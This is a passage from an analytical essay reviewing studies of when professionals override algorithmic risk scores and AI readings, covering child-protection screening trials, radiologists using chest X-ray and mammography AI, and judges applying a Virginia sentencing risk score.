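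Having scores changed which children the teams chose among those with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited when the team had no score and on about 11% when it had one. The investigators did not normally see the scores, so the increase probably wasn't just the result of looking harder.

Among children who scored 16 or more, the researchers also looked at hospital visits in the six months before the report. The teams could not see these visits. By this measure, the children whom teams investigated without the score had suffered less recent harm than those they did not investigate, by 0.24 standard deviations. When teams had the score, the two groups were about equal.

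The closed cases provide the broadest test. Random assignment gave both groups of teams children who were in about equal danger. Nobody investigated the children in closed cases, so if the children in one group's closed cases later came to less harm, its teams must have picked safer children to leave alone. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, but the difference is only borderline significant.

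These figures allow a rough estimate of how much more harm the visits prevented when teams had the score. Teams closed about 70% of cases. If the children in those cases were 0.06 standard deviations safer than under teams without the score, the 30% whom the teams investigated must have been in about 0.14 more danger. Yet total harm fell by 0.05, so the investigated children ended up slightly less harmed than their counterparts. The visits must therefore have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per investigated child.

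That is a large effect to expect from better-chosen visits. For comparison, children the county moved to foster care during the trial had a harm index 0.46 higher than other children. Perhaps visits to the right families are very effective, or the score helped in some other way, or the estimated fall in harm is partly due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to tell which explanation is right.

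Grimon and Mills suggest that workers may have chosen children partly by how much a visit would help. That would fit the flat investigation rate, but the tests in their paper mostly measure danger. The tests are good evidence that the teams found endangered children whom the score did not single out. It remains a plausible guess that the teams could also tell which endangered children would gain much from a visit.

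### How a summary of the past could help

Grimon and Mills examined the teams' notes to find out why a score based on old records made people better at judging new allegations. When the score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The researchers think the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for what had changed.

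Harm fell clearly in difficult cases, which were those where the notes showed uncertainty, the discussion took at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital. It hardly fell in other cases.

If this explanation is right, the score helped workers use their own information better, and comparing each decision with the score would miss that improvement. But the score's value may have mattered less than the pause to look it up. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that any score might have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

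### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The law did not allow the algorithm to decide cases alone in the trial. Grimon and Mills instead calculated the best results the algorithm could have achieved alone, using data on the children whose teams had no score.

1. Rank these children by the score that the teams did not see.
2. Assume that the algorithm investigates the highest-scoring 30%, the same share as the teams did.
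3. Place each child in one of four cells, according to what the team did and what the algorithm would have done.
4. Fill in the harm each child would have suffered under the algorithm's decision, and take the average.

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would close |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the recorded harm | Assume that losing the visit does no harm, and use the recorded harm |
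| **Team closed** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the recorded harm | Use the recorded harm |

The two cells where team and algorithm agree need no guesswork. In the bottom-left cell, the algorithm sends a visitor to a child whom the team left alone. If *y* is the child's recorded harm and *R* is the assumed benefit of a visit, the new figure is

max(*y* − *R*, lowest possible harm)

With *R* set at 0.5, a child's harm index of 1.2 drops to 0.7. A child who never went to hospital already has the minimum index, so it can't improve. Nobody knows the true *R*, so the researchers tried a range of values.

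The top-right cell contains the assumption that favors the algorithm. The team investigated these children and the algorithm would not have, so some of them might have fared worse under the algorithm. The calculation ignores this. It treats the team's visits as useless wherever the algorithm disagrees with them, while crediting the algorithm's own visits with a benefit. The algorithm therefore can't do worse than teams working without a score. (If some investigations are bad for children, the real best case would be better still.)

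Even against this generous estimate, teams with the score did better at every assumed benefit below one standard deviation, which the researchers consider the realistic range, but the difference was not statistically significant. With larger assumed benefits, the two were about equal.

The paper's abstract says that such comparisons "confirm" that humans and the algorithm complement each other, which is too strong because the difference could be due to chance. Still, the teams did no worse than the algorithm even though the calculation is biased in its favor, so the result gives no reason to think the county would have gained much by letting this score decide.

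A different algorithm might do better, since this one predicted removal from home and the researchers used the simplest possible rule, investigating the highest scores first. They also tried a hypothetical rule with perfect foresight, which selects the 30% of children who later suffered the most harm. A visit would have to prevent more than half a standard deviation of harm for even that rule to outperform teams that had the score.

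The rule with perfect foresight would have left out about two-thirds of the families that workers investigated. The workers' choices therefore overlapped with the worst outcomes in about a third of cases, close to the 30% expected from picking 30% of children at random. But a visit that works removes a child from the group who later come to harm, so a team that visited exactly the right families could still score badly on this measure.

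### High-scoring children whom nobody investigated

A county could require an investigation above a set score and leave other decisions to its teams. This would help if the high-scoring children whom teams choose not to investigate are coming to harm.

In the group without scores, children who would have scored 20 and whose cases the teams closed had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was only about 0.1. The estimated difference is 0.46 (p = 0.070). Teams investigated children with this score about equally often in both groups, so they must have chosen different children to investigate.

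The trial's most direct evidence about disagreement with the score comes from children who received a score of 20 but whom teams decided not to visit. These children were harmed about as often as the average child in the trial. Requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have reached many endangered children before the county had the tool, but far fewer once teams were using it.

This evidence still has limits. The comparison uses only children at a single point on the scale, and it measures only what happened without a visit. If a visit would have prevented most of the remaining harm, closing those cases was a mistake even though the harm was only average. Strictly speaking, these closures also weren't overrides, because the Colorado tool gave a prediction without recommending a decision.

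### Who gets investigated

When teams did not have the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and girls, had a higher harm index than other children. These gaps were 55% to 82% smaller when teams had the score, but none of the reductions is statistically significant.

The score seems to have had a large effect on investigations of Black children whom it rated as low-risk. Without it, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child with such a score. With it, the gap was about 2 points. (The paper's text gives the first gap as 60 points, which doesn't match its own regression.)

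This finding is encouraging but weak. The trial included only 170 Black children, and groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The estimated effect is about half as large, and no longer significant, when the researchers add hospitals' records of race to the county's. The analysis they planned in advance, which uses the full 1 to 20 scale instead of splitting children at the median, also gives no significant result.

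It is clearer which cases would have been investigated using the algorithm alone, because working that out requires only the scores and no guesses about outcomes. Investigating the highest-scoring 30% would have meant significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than teams carried out without the score. The researchers estimate that these extra investigations would not have reduced harm to these children more than teams with the score did. The workers' discretion therefore prevented a disparity that using the score alone would have created, though it is less certain that the score removed a disparity in the workers' own decisions.

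### A larger study without random assignment

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States, where a technical constraint meant that screening teams could see scores only in the morning. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 and compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed. This comparison gives a fair estimate if both would have changed in the same way without the scores. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool.

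Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and, among the cases they did take up, sent more to a less intrusive kind of assessment. Their decisions on higher-risk reports did not change. This is a sensible way to use a score, because low risk limits how much an investigation can help. As in the Colorado trial, workers did not treat a high score as sufficient reason to investigate.

The effects were small and faded over time. Most trials are too short to detect such fading. In Colorado, the reduction in harm was similar for children reported in each of the first three quarters of the sample. There was no reduction in the last quarter, but the researchers could follow those children only briefly.

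### Northampton County

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found a more straightforward response in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Their randomized trial ran for 14 months and covered 4,752 referrals. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and those with access to the score saw it alongside the standard case records.

Access to the score led to more services and more foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

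The Centre for Social Data Analytics (CSDA) in Auckland developed the tools in both trials. CSDA (2021) announced the Northampton contract and described a score that would predict a child's future involvement with the child-welfare system. Yet one group of professionals acted on high scores, while the other seemed not to.

The results in Colorado and Northampton most likely differed because the staff were making different decisions. The Colorado teams could only choose whether to send an investigator, and the law and the new allegation largely settled that. The investigators who later recommended services or removal did not normally see the score. In Northampton, supervisors used the score to decide where to look more closely, and the effects were on services and placements. A long family history may be a good reason to offer help once the agency is already looking at the family, even if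 it is a poor reason to open an investigation over a trivial allegation.

The Colorado trial may also have missed some effects of this kind. It found no change in removals, but only about 2% of the children were removed from home during the trial, so even a large change could have gone undetected.

The two benefits also differ, because Grimon and Mills counted hospital visits, while Baron and colleagues report a fall in later maltreatment referrals. Referrals depend on who is around to make them. In Colorado, they fell by only 5%, which could easily be chance, even though injuries fell by 21%. Children who receive services see more professionals who might report maltreatment, so a fall in their referrals is impressive. Children in foster care have left the home that prompted the original report, so a fall in their referrals does not show whether removing them was worth the disruption.

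*New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate* (LehighValleyNews.com) reports that the county's software predicts whether a child will be in out-of-home care within a year. The chance is about 1% for children in the lowest risk category and 38% for those in the highest. A supervisor who sees a high score can make the prediction come true by arranging a placement, or make it false by arranging services that let the child stay safely at home. A count of correct predictions would favor the placement, although the services may do more for the child.

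### Access to a score is not a test of overrides

Both trials randomized whether staff saw a score. Staff who saw it could always disagree with it, so neither trial had a group in which overrides were forbidden.

Suppose 100 children are injured when teams have no score and 80 when they have one. The teams' overrides are useful if always following the score would lead to 90 injuries, but harmful if it would lead to 70. The trial's results would be 100 and 80 in either case. Grimon and Mills try to estimate how many injuries would occur if the score were always followed, using their calculation for the algorithm alone.

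The Colorado results are still more favorable to human discretion than those from Northampton. The Colorado teams did not investigate more high-scoring children, so any gain must have come from how they chose among children with similar scores. In Northampton, the gain could have come entirely from supervisors acting on high scores, so their overrides might have been good, bad or too rare to matter.

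A county could also restrict discretion without learning how useful it is. According to the LehighValleyNews.com report, Northampton at one point used the score to check hotline reports that a screener had decided to close. If the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor didn't have to read the file. This rule saves time, and low-scoring children have less to gain from a visit if the score is accurate. But it removes the supervisor's chance to notice when a low score is wrong, as many were during the software fault in Allegheny County.

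A county could test overrides directly by randomizing cases in which a team wants to close the case of a high-scoring child. It would exclude any children the law forbids it to investigate, then randomly choose half of the rest to be visited by an investigator. Comparing hospital records for the two groups would show how much a visit reduces harm. If children in both groups came to harm equally often, the team's decisions to close would not have increased harm, even if many children in both groups were harmed.

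The lottery would have to be large and would probably need several counties. The Colorado trial needed 4,681 children to find a borderline effect on injuries, and only some children have both a high score and a team that wants to close the case. A test would be easier to run for low scores. Supervisors could read a random sample of the files they are allowed to skip because of a low score and record how often they find a reason to investigate.

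## Radiologists who disagree with AI readings

Experimenters can easily withhold a patient's notes or an AI's prediction from a radiologist, whereas they can't make a caseworker forget what a caller told her. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied access to both the notes and the prediction in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. This let them measure the value of the radiologists' private information separately from the value of the AI.

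### Chest X-rays with and without the patient's history

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. They always saw the image, and sometimes they also saw the patient's history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Sometimes they saw predictions from CheXpert, a 2019 AI that estimates the probability of various chest conditions from the image alone. The history therefore gave the radiologists information that CheXpert didn't have.

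For each condition, the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of them read different patients under each arrangement. A group of 33 in Vietnam read the same 60 patients four times, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The readings from these two groups show how a radiologist's assessment of the same patient changed between arrangements.

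Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors tend to order further tests only when a radiologist sees something worrying. To avoid this selective labels problem, the researchers had five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai read all 324 cases. They measured accuracy as agreement with this panel, counting a condition as present if the five gave it an average probability above 50%.

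By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. But a formula that combined the radiologists' unaided judgments with the AI's predictions did better than the AI alone, so their judgments contained information the AI's predictions lacked.

Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the panel's verdicts. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to this gap on average, even though it moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to those predictions. The radiologists also took 4% longer when they saw the predictions.

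The benefit of the patient history may be slightly overstated, because the panel had read it too. If a doctor's note pointed everyone toward the wrong diagnosis, participants who saw the note would agree with the panel more often without being right more often. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other definitions of the correct answer, but all of them relied on radiologists' opinions.

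The AI's predictions had little effect on average because gains and losses roughly canceled out. The predictions helped when they were close to zero, meaning that the condition was almost certainly absent, and did harm when they were in the middle of the range. They helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. The losses are odd, because a radiologist who used the predictions correctly would give uninformative ones little weight and do no worse on average for having seen them.

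### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two mistakes. The first, automation neglect, is giving the AI's prediction too little weight relative to one's own judgment. (The opposite, automation bias, may have affected the Allegheny County staff who saw false flags.) The second, signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence when it partly reflects what the radiologist has already taken into account.

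Suppose 20% of patients sent for an X-ray have pneumonia. The odds are then 1 to 4, or one patient with pneumonia for every four without it. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. She multiplies the odds by four and gets 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of pneumonia.

The AI analyzes the same image and gives a probability of 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. Suppose its estimate already accounts for the shadow and for finer details that make the shadow less worrying. The best estimate is then 33%, so the radiologist should lower hers.

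But she might compare the AI's 33% with the usual 20% and conclude that the AI has found evidence of pneumonia. The AI's odds of 1 to 2 are twice the usual odds of 1 to 4, so she doubles her own odds from even to 2 to 1, or 67%. Her estimate should have fallen, but it rose because she counted the shadow twice.

| | Odds of pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average patient | 1 to 4 | 20% |
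| Radiologist after seeing the shadow | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| AI's prediction | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Correct estimate from both | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Radiologist who counts the shadow twice | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The same radiologist if she gives the AI little weight | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |

Now suppose the patient's notes mention a persistent cough, and that among patients with similar X-rays, such a cough is twice as common in those with pneumonia as in those without it. The AI's prediction doesn't reflect the cough, so the cough is new evidence, and it doubles the correct odds of pneumonia from 1:2 to 1:1. A radiologist who says 50% is now right to disagree with the AI, but only because of the cough.

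The last row of the table uses the researchers' model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's factor) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The AI's factor is how much its prediction multiplies the odds. A radiologist who makes neither mistake has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a factor that includes only what the AI adds to her own reading. In the example, that factor is one half. With signal dependence neglect, she instead compares the AI's prediction with the average patient and uses a factor of two. Automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*.

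The researchers' best-fitting version had signal dependence neglect, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. In the example, the radiologist's own odds are even, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so *d* has no effect. The low *b* gives the AI too little weight, shrinking its factor from 2 to about 1.2. She ends up at 55% rather than 67%, which avoids most of the error from double counting.

Automation neglect alone would do no harm, because radiologists would still move in the right direction, but not far enough. Double counting can explain why some predictions made radiologists less accurate. The researchers estimated that it would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and in those readings the AI increased their average error by 4 percentage points. In another 25%, it would push them in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI reduced their error by nearly 10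 points.

The model predicts a reduction of only about 2 points in that second group, so the two mistakes don't fully explain the radiologists' behavior. The estimates also assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything she noticed that the AI's prediction also reflects. Still, models without double counting did not reproduce any of the harm from uncertain predictions.

### Dividing the X-rays between radiologists and the AI

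A hospital could avoid both mistakes by deciding in advance who reads each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction. The AI alone did better than radiologists, even those who had seen its prediction, when that prediction was close to zero, but radiologists did better when it was uncertain.

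The best division of cases between AI and radiologists depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a type of shadow seen in pneumonia, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, a radiologist should be involved in about half of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. Overrides would be rare under this policy because radiologists would seldom see a prediction they could override.

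These results come from an experiment on past cases, so no patient's treatment was at stake. The participants still seem to have taken it seriously, because they were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the X-rays. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

A more important limitation is that the radiologists had little experience with the AI. They saw 50 examples of its predictions beforehand, and someone who used the same tool every day for a year might learn when to trust it. Better self-knowledge might also help, since later work by Daniel Martin, cited in the paper, found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI.

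### AI that also reads the notes

CheXpert is also old, and newer models can use the patient's history as well as the image. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports from images, earlier scans and clinical context. The model's predecessor scored 51.4 out of 60 on a simulated British radiology exam that 40% to 59% of candidates pass at the first attempt. No country has approved either model for use with patients.

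Radiologists who rely on the history could lose their advantage if such models work well, but a model can have the notes and still combine them badly with the image. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether chest X-rays were normal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which both now have successors, were right 83% of the time when they received the X-ray with its accompanying text. When the researchers substituted text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18% for GPT-5 and 17% for Gemini. When they substituted the wrong X-ray instead, both models still gave the original answer 82% of the time.

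Trusting the text may be more reasonable than it looks. The paper describes the text as clinical history in some places and as a radiologist's report on the image in others, and such a report often deserves trust. But notes sometimes contain mistakes or end up in the wrong patient's file. A radiologist could catch such an error by looking at the image, without any private information.

Irrelevant notes were less of a problem for these two models. Adding up to five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, reduced their accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. Some weaker models lost more than 10.

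The history also helps more with some conditions than with others. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of chest X-ray readings with the readers' written reasoning, readings that mentioned the clinical context were right 29.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for the rest. The benefit was greatest for conditions such as a collapsed lung, where the doctor who ordered the X-ray had often named or hinted at the diagnosis, so some of the radiologist's private information is another doctor's opinion.

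An AI given only images may still duplicate what the doctor knows. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) points out that image models can pick up a surprising amount about a patient's background from an X-ray. If a model's accuracy comes partly from these clues, its prediction adds less than that accuracy suggests to what a radiologist knows from reading the notes. A radiologist who treated the prediction as independent evidence would then count some of the same information twice.

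Language models can also give reasons for their advice, which may make wrong advice harder to reject. *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which ten readers used such advice on 100 chest scans. From this small sample of readers, the researchers suggested that expertise may protect against persuasive but incorrect explanations.

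### AI flags that a Swedish panel could dismiss

Radiologists already use AI with real patients in breast screening. In many European programs, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either flags it as suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses it and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that ran from April 2021 to June 2022, added an AI as a third reader. The AI could send a mammogram for discussion, but only the radiologists could recall the woman. Of 54,991 women, 5,480 had a mammogram that went to discussion, and the radiologists recalled 1,348. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the results, which Karin Dembrower and colleagues published in *Radiology* in March 2025. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

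| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the panel dismissed the flag 95% of the time. But the women it did recall in these cases were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those it recalled when only one radiologist had flagged the mammogram. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists rely less on the AI than on one another, and that this may hide some of the AI's benefit.

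The 22% cancer yield among recalled women doesn't show whether the panel dismissed many cancers, because it leaves out the women who weren't recalled. Out of every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, the panel recalled 46, of whom 10 had cancer, and dismissed the flags of the other 954. If those 954 women had been just like the 46, about 210 of them would have had cancer, which is far too many to be believable. If the panel had picked out nearly all the suspicious mammograms, perhaps 2 of the 954 would have had cancer.

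The panel could have held the AI and the radiologists to the same standard and still produced this difference in yield. Suppose it recalls anyone whose risk is above 2%. Of 1,000 women flagged by the AI, 46 might have an obvious abnormality and a 22% risk, while the other 954 have a risk close to zero. Of 1,000 flagged by a radiologist, 142 might have a risk of about 3.4%, while the other 858 are below 2%. The panel would recall the 46 and the 142, and the yields would be 22% and 3.4%. The researchers acknowledge that the AI may simply have flagged abnormalities that are harder for a radiologist to see.

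The last column is more informative, although it gives only minimums. At least 10 in every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with at least 5 in every 1,000 flagged by only one radiologist. So if a flag from a single radiologist is worth discussing, a flag from the AI alone seems to be too.

The trial also recorded overrides in the other direction, in which the panel recalled women whose mammograms the AI had not flagged. Only about one in every 30 to 40 of these recalls found a cancer that the AI had missed, and the rest were false alarms.

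To learn about the dismissed flags, researchers have to wait to see which women develop cancer. The ScreenTrustCAD researchers plan to compare the number of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings, usually after symptoms appear) that follow dismissed AI flags with the number that follow dismissed radiologists' flags. This evidence will also be imperfect, partly because some early cancers that a recall would have found might never have caused symptoms.

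### Alerts and "normal" tags in Germany

German radiologists were much more willing to follow an AI's warnings. In the PRAIM study, 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites could choose whether to read each mammogram with AI support. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI.

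The software made a prediction only when its confidence was high. It tagged 59% of these mammograms as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had first judged the mammogram unsuspicious. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

| | Alerts | "Normal" tags |
|---|---|---|
| **Number shown** | 2,233 | 154,891 |
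| **Radiologists' response** | Accepted 1,077 and rejected 1,156 | Sent 8,032 to the panel anyway |
| **Women recalled** | 541 after an accepted alert | 1,905 despite the tag |
| **Cancers found** | 204 | 20 |
| **Recalls for each cancer found** | 2.7 | 95 |

Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues say it is unknown whether those rejections were correct. About 19% of the women with accepted alerts turned out to have cancer. If the women with rejected alerts had half that risk, about 110 of them had cancer too, but there may have been very few if the radiologists chose well. The researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years.

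The accepted alerts were clearly useful. The researchers say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but in each case only one radiologist changed her mind after the alert, and the second reader might have caught some of the cancers without the AI.

Radiologists found few cancers by overriding "normal" tags. They recalled 1,905 women to find 20 cancers, so about 94 women had unnecessary tests for each cancer found. The researchers calculated that if every "normal" tag had been final, screening with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it, compared with 17.6% in the actual results. Recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, instead of 2.5% lower.

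Forbidding these overrides would therefore have saved a lot of work and worry, but the 20 cancers would have been missed or found later. The radiologists might also have found more cancers if they had looked longer at the mammograms tagged as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on mammograms with no tag or alert.

The comparison with screening without AI needs some caution because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used the AI-supported viewer to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to another program for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the group without AI. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to the radiologists who used both programs for similar mammograms. Several other methods gave similar results.

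AI support seems to have helped more here than in the chest X-ray experiment. One possible reason is that the German software showed no prediction when it was uncertain, and uncertain predictions were the ones that worsened radiologists' performance in that experiment. Another is that the German radiologists had to form their own opinion before they saw an alert. But the task and the AI also differed, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

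### Dismissed flags three years later

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used mammogram records from two London screening centers, mostly from 2016, so they already knew who had developed cancer over the following 39 months. For 45,602 women, they replaced the second of the two original readers with an AI from Google. Where the centers' rules called for a further opinion, pairs of readers drawn from a group of 22 looked at the mammogram and made the final decision.

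The readers dismissed the AI's flags for 2,400 women, of whom 93 (about 4%) had cancer, compared with 20% of the women recalled under this system. The readers had evidently noticed something that separated the AI's true alarms from its false ones.

The readers still gave up most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Of the 93 cancers they dismissed, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening. The AI or the first reader had flagged about a third of all the interval and next-round cancers in the study, but only 8% to 9% of all these cancers led to a recall after the final decision, compared with about 6% when two people did the initial reading. But the readers also spared about 25 women an unnecessary recall for each cancer they dismissed.

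Some of the 93 dismissals may have been reasonable. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women. In 36 of the 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reader who saw nothing suspicious there was right about that area. In another 20, the AI had marked the cancer but also places without cancer, which may have made its warning less convincing.

Readers often gave a good reason for dismissing a flag. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a live program in Aberdeen. Readers there took another look at 1,345 women whom the AI had flagged but the usual two readers had not recalled. They recalled 55, or 4.1%, and 11 of the 55 had cancer. Both proportions are almost the same as those for cases flagged only by the AI in Sweden. A panel had already discussed four of the 11 cancers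 before the AI's flag prompted another look.

The readers dismissed the other 1,290 flags, in 54% of cases because the mammogram had not changed noticeably since an earlier one, in 30% because the marked area looked benign, and in a few because the woman had scars from previous surgery. It will take three years of follow-up to show how many of these reasons were sound.

When a woman had earlier mammograms, the readers could check for changes, which seems like very useful information that Google's AI didn't use. Of the 93 women in London whose cancers the readers dismissed, 75% had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women in the AI group whose cases went to a final decision. In about two-thirds of the dismissed cancers with earlier mammograms, the readers said that those images had affected their decision. Comparing images could sometimes have given false reassurance,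 because a slow-growing cancer may not look very different from one screening to the next. The comparison may still have helped overall, because it probably also led to many of the 2,307 correct dismissals.

The German software already uses earlier mammograms when they are available, so radiologists there have less reason to dismiss a flag on the grounds that nothing has changed since the earlier images.

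Skepticism toward AI can also be useful. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how second readers responded to a first reading by an AI and by a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that they corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (81% versus 85%), because it raised more false alarms than a human reader did.

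Both this study and the London one used past cases, and the London readers could see which opinion came from the AI. In a live program, readers might be more cautious about dismissing a flag because they know a mistake could leave a woman's cancer undetected.

### A trial of whole teams

The Swedish MASAI trial studied patients in actual screening and has complete follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening by two radiologists. For the other half, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

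Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

As in the child-protection trials, these results don't show whether the professionals were right to disagree with the algorithm. To find out, researchers would need to know how many of the 82 women with interval cancers had a suspicious area that the AI marked but a radiologist dismissed, and how many healthy women avoided a recall because of such dismissals.

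## Overrides that pursue aims the algorithm leaves out

Radiologists and the makers of screening software both want to find cancers without too many false alarms. A judge passing sentence, however, may have aims that the makers of a risk score did not have in mind. She might read that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still give him probation because she thinks teenagers are less to blame for what they do. If he commits another crime, a study of reoffending will count her override as an error, even if she predicted it.

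The effect can be large. Suppose 50 young defendants each have a 40% chance of reoffending, 50 older ones each have a 20% chance, and the prisons have room for 50 people. An algorithm that considers only risk imprisons the young, and 10 of the 50 people it frees reoffend. A judge who knows all these risks exactly, but blames the young less, imprisons the older group, and 20 of the 50 people she frees reoffend. Twice as many people reoffend under her decisions, even though she made no mistake about anyone's risk. She appears to rank defendants' risks differently from the algorithm, but she is applying a different risk threshold to each age group.

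Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem omitted payoffs bias. As an argument in defense of overrides, it runs as follows.

1. The algorithm predicts one outcome, such as a new felony conviction.
2. The decision-maker is entitled to weigh other things too.
3. So a worse result on the predicted outcome does not show that she judged badly.

The conclusion is valid but limited, because a judge may be entitled to show mercy and still have misread the criminal record. Defending her overrides would require showing that she pursued another aim and that this aim explains the worse result.

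The second premise is easiest to accept in sentencing, where judges may also consider deterrence and retribution, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out. It is also strong in university admissions, where nobody has agreed on a single outcome for officers to maximize. Child-protection staff have to consider how much danger the child is in, whether a visit would help, and whether it justifies the intrusion.

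This argument is harder to make about bail, because the law limits what judges may consider. In New York they could consider only the risk of flight, and in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, only misconduct. They also checked several other aims, and most judges still did worse than the algorithm. A bail judge who spares young people jail out of sympathy hasn't made a prediction error, but she has departed from the law, so her sympathy explains the override without justifying it.

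### Young defendants in Virginia

In 1994, Virginia set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, to free beds for violent ones. It designed a risk score for this purpose and introduced it statewide in July 2002. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies how judges used the score.

The score applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It predicts a new felony conviction within three years, using facts such as criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more prior incarcerations add only nine. If the total falls below a cutoff, a checked box on the front of the judge's worksheet recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation instead of jail.

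Judges followed only 44% of these recommendations. Many sentences come from plea agreements, so some of the overrides were probably prosecutors' choices. The recommendation still had some influence. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it.

Judges also consistently departed from the score in favor of young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that defendants under 23 received sentences about 25% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score. Part of this gap would appear even if judges ignored age, because a 22-year-old starts with 13 points for youth and so can have a much lighter record than a 40-year-old with the same total. But the gap was still about 23% after the researchers adjusted for the sentence the guidelines recommended, the judge, and a second risk score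 of their own.

Stevenson and Doleac attribute the leniency to a long tradition of giving young people lighter sentences because they are more impulsive and less mature. That seems likely, but judges who didn't realize how strongly youth predicts reoffending would produce much the same pattern, and some may not have known what went into the score. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the tool. It also cites Stevenson and Slobogin's warning about the opposite danger, that a judge who doesn't know that youth raised a defendant's score may take the score as a sign of bad character, and so punish him for being young.

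### What happened to incarceration and reoffending

The tool did not reduce incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed for defendants eligible for a score and for those who were not. Sentences became about 10% longer for the fifth of eligible defendants with the highest predicted scores and about 7% shorter for the fifth with the lowest, and the changes canceled out.

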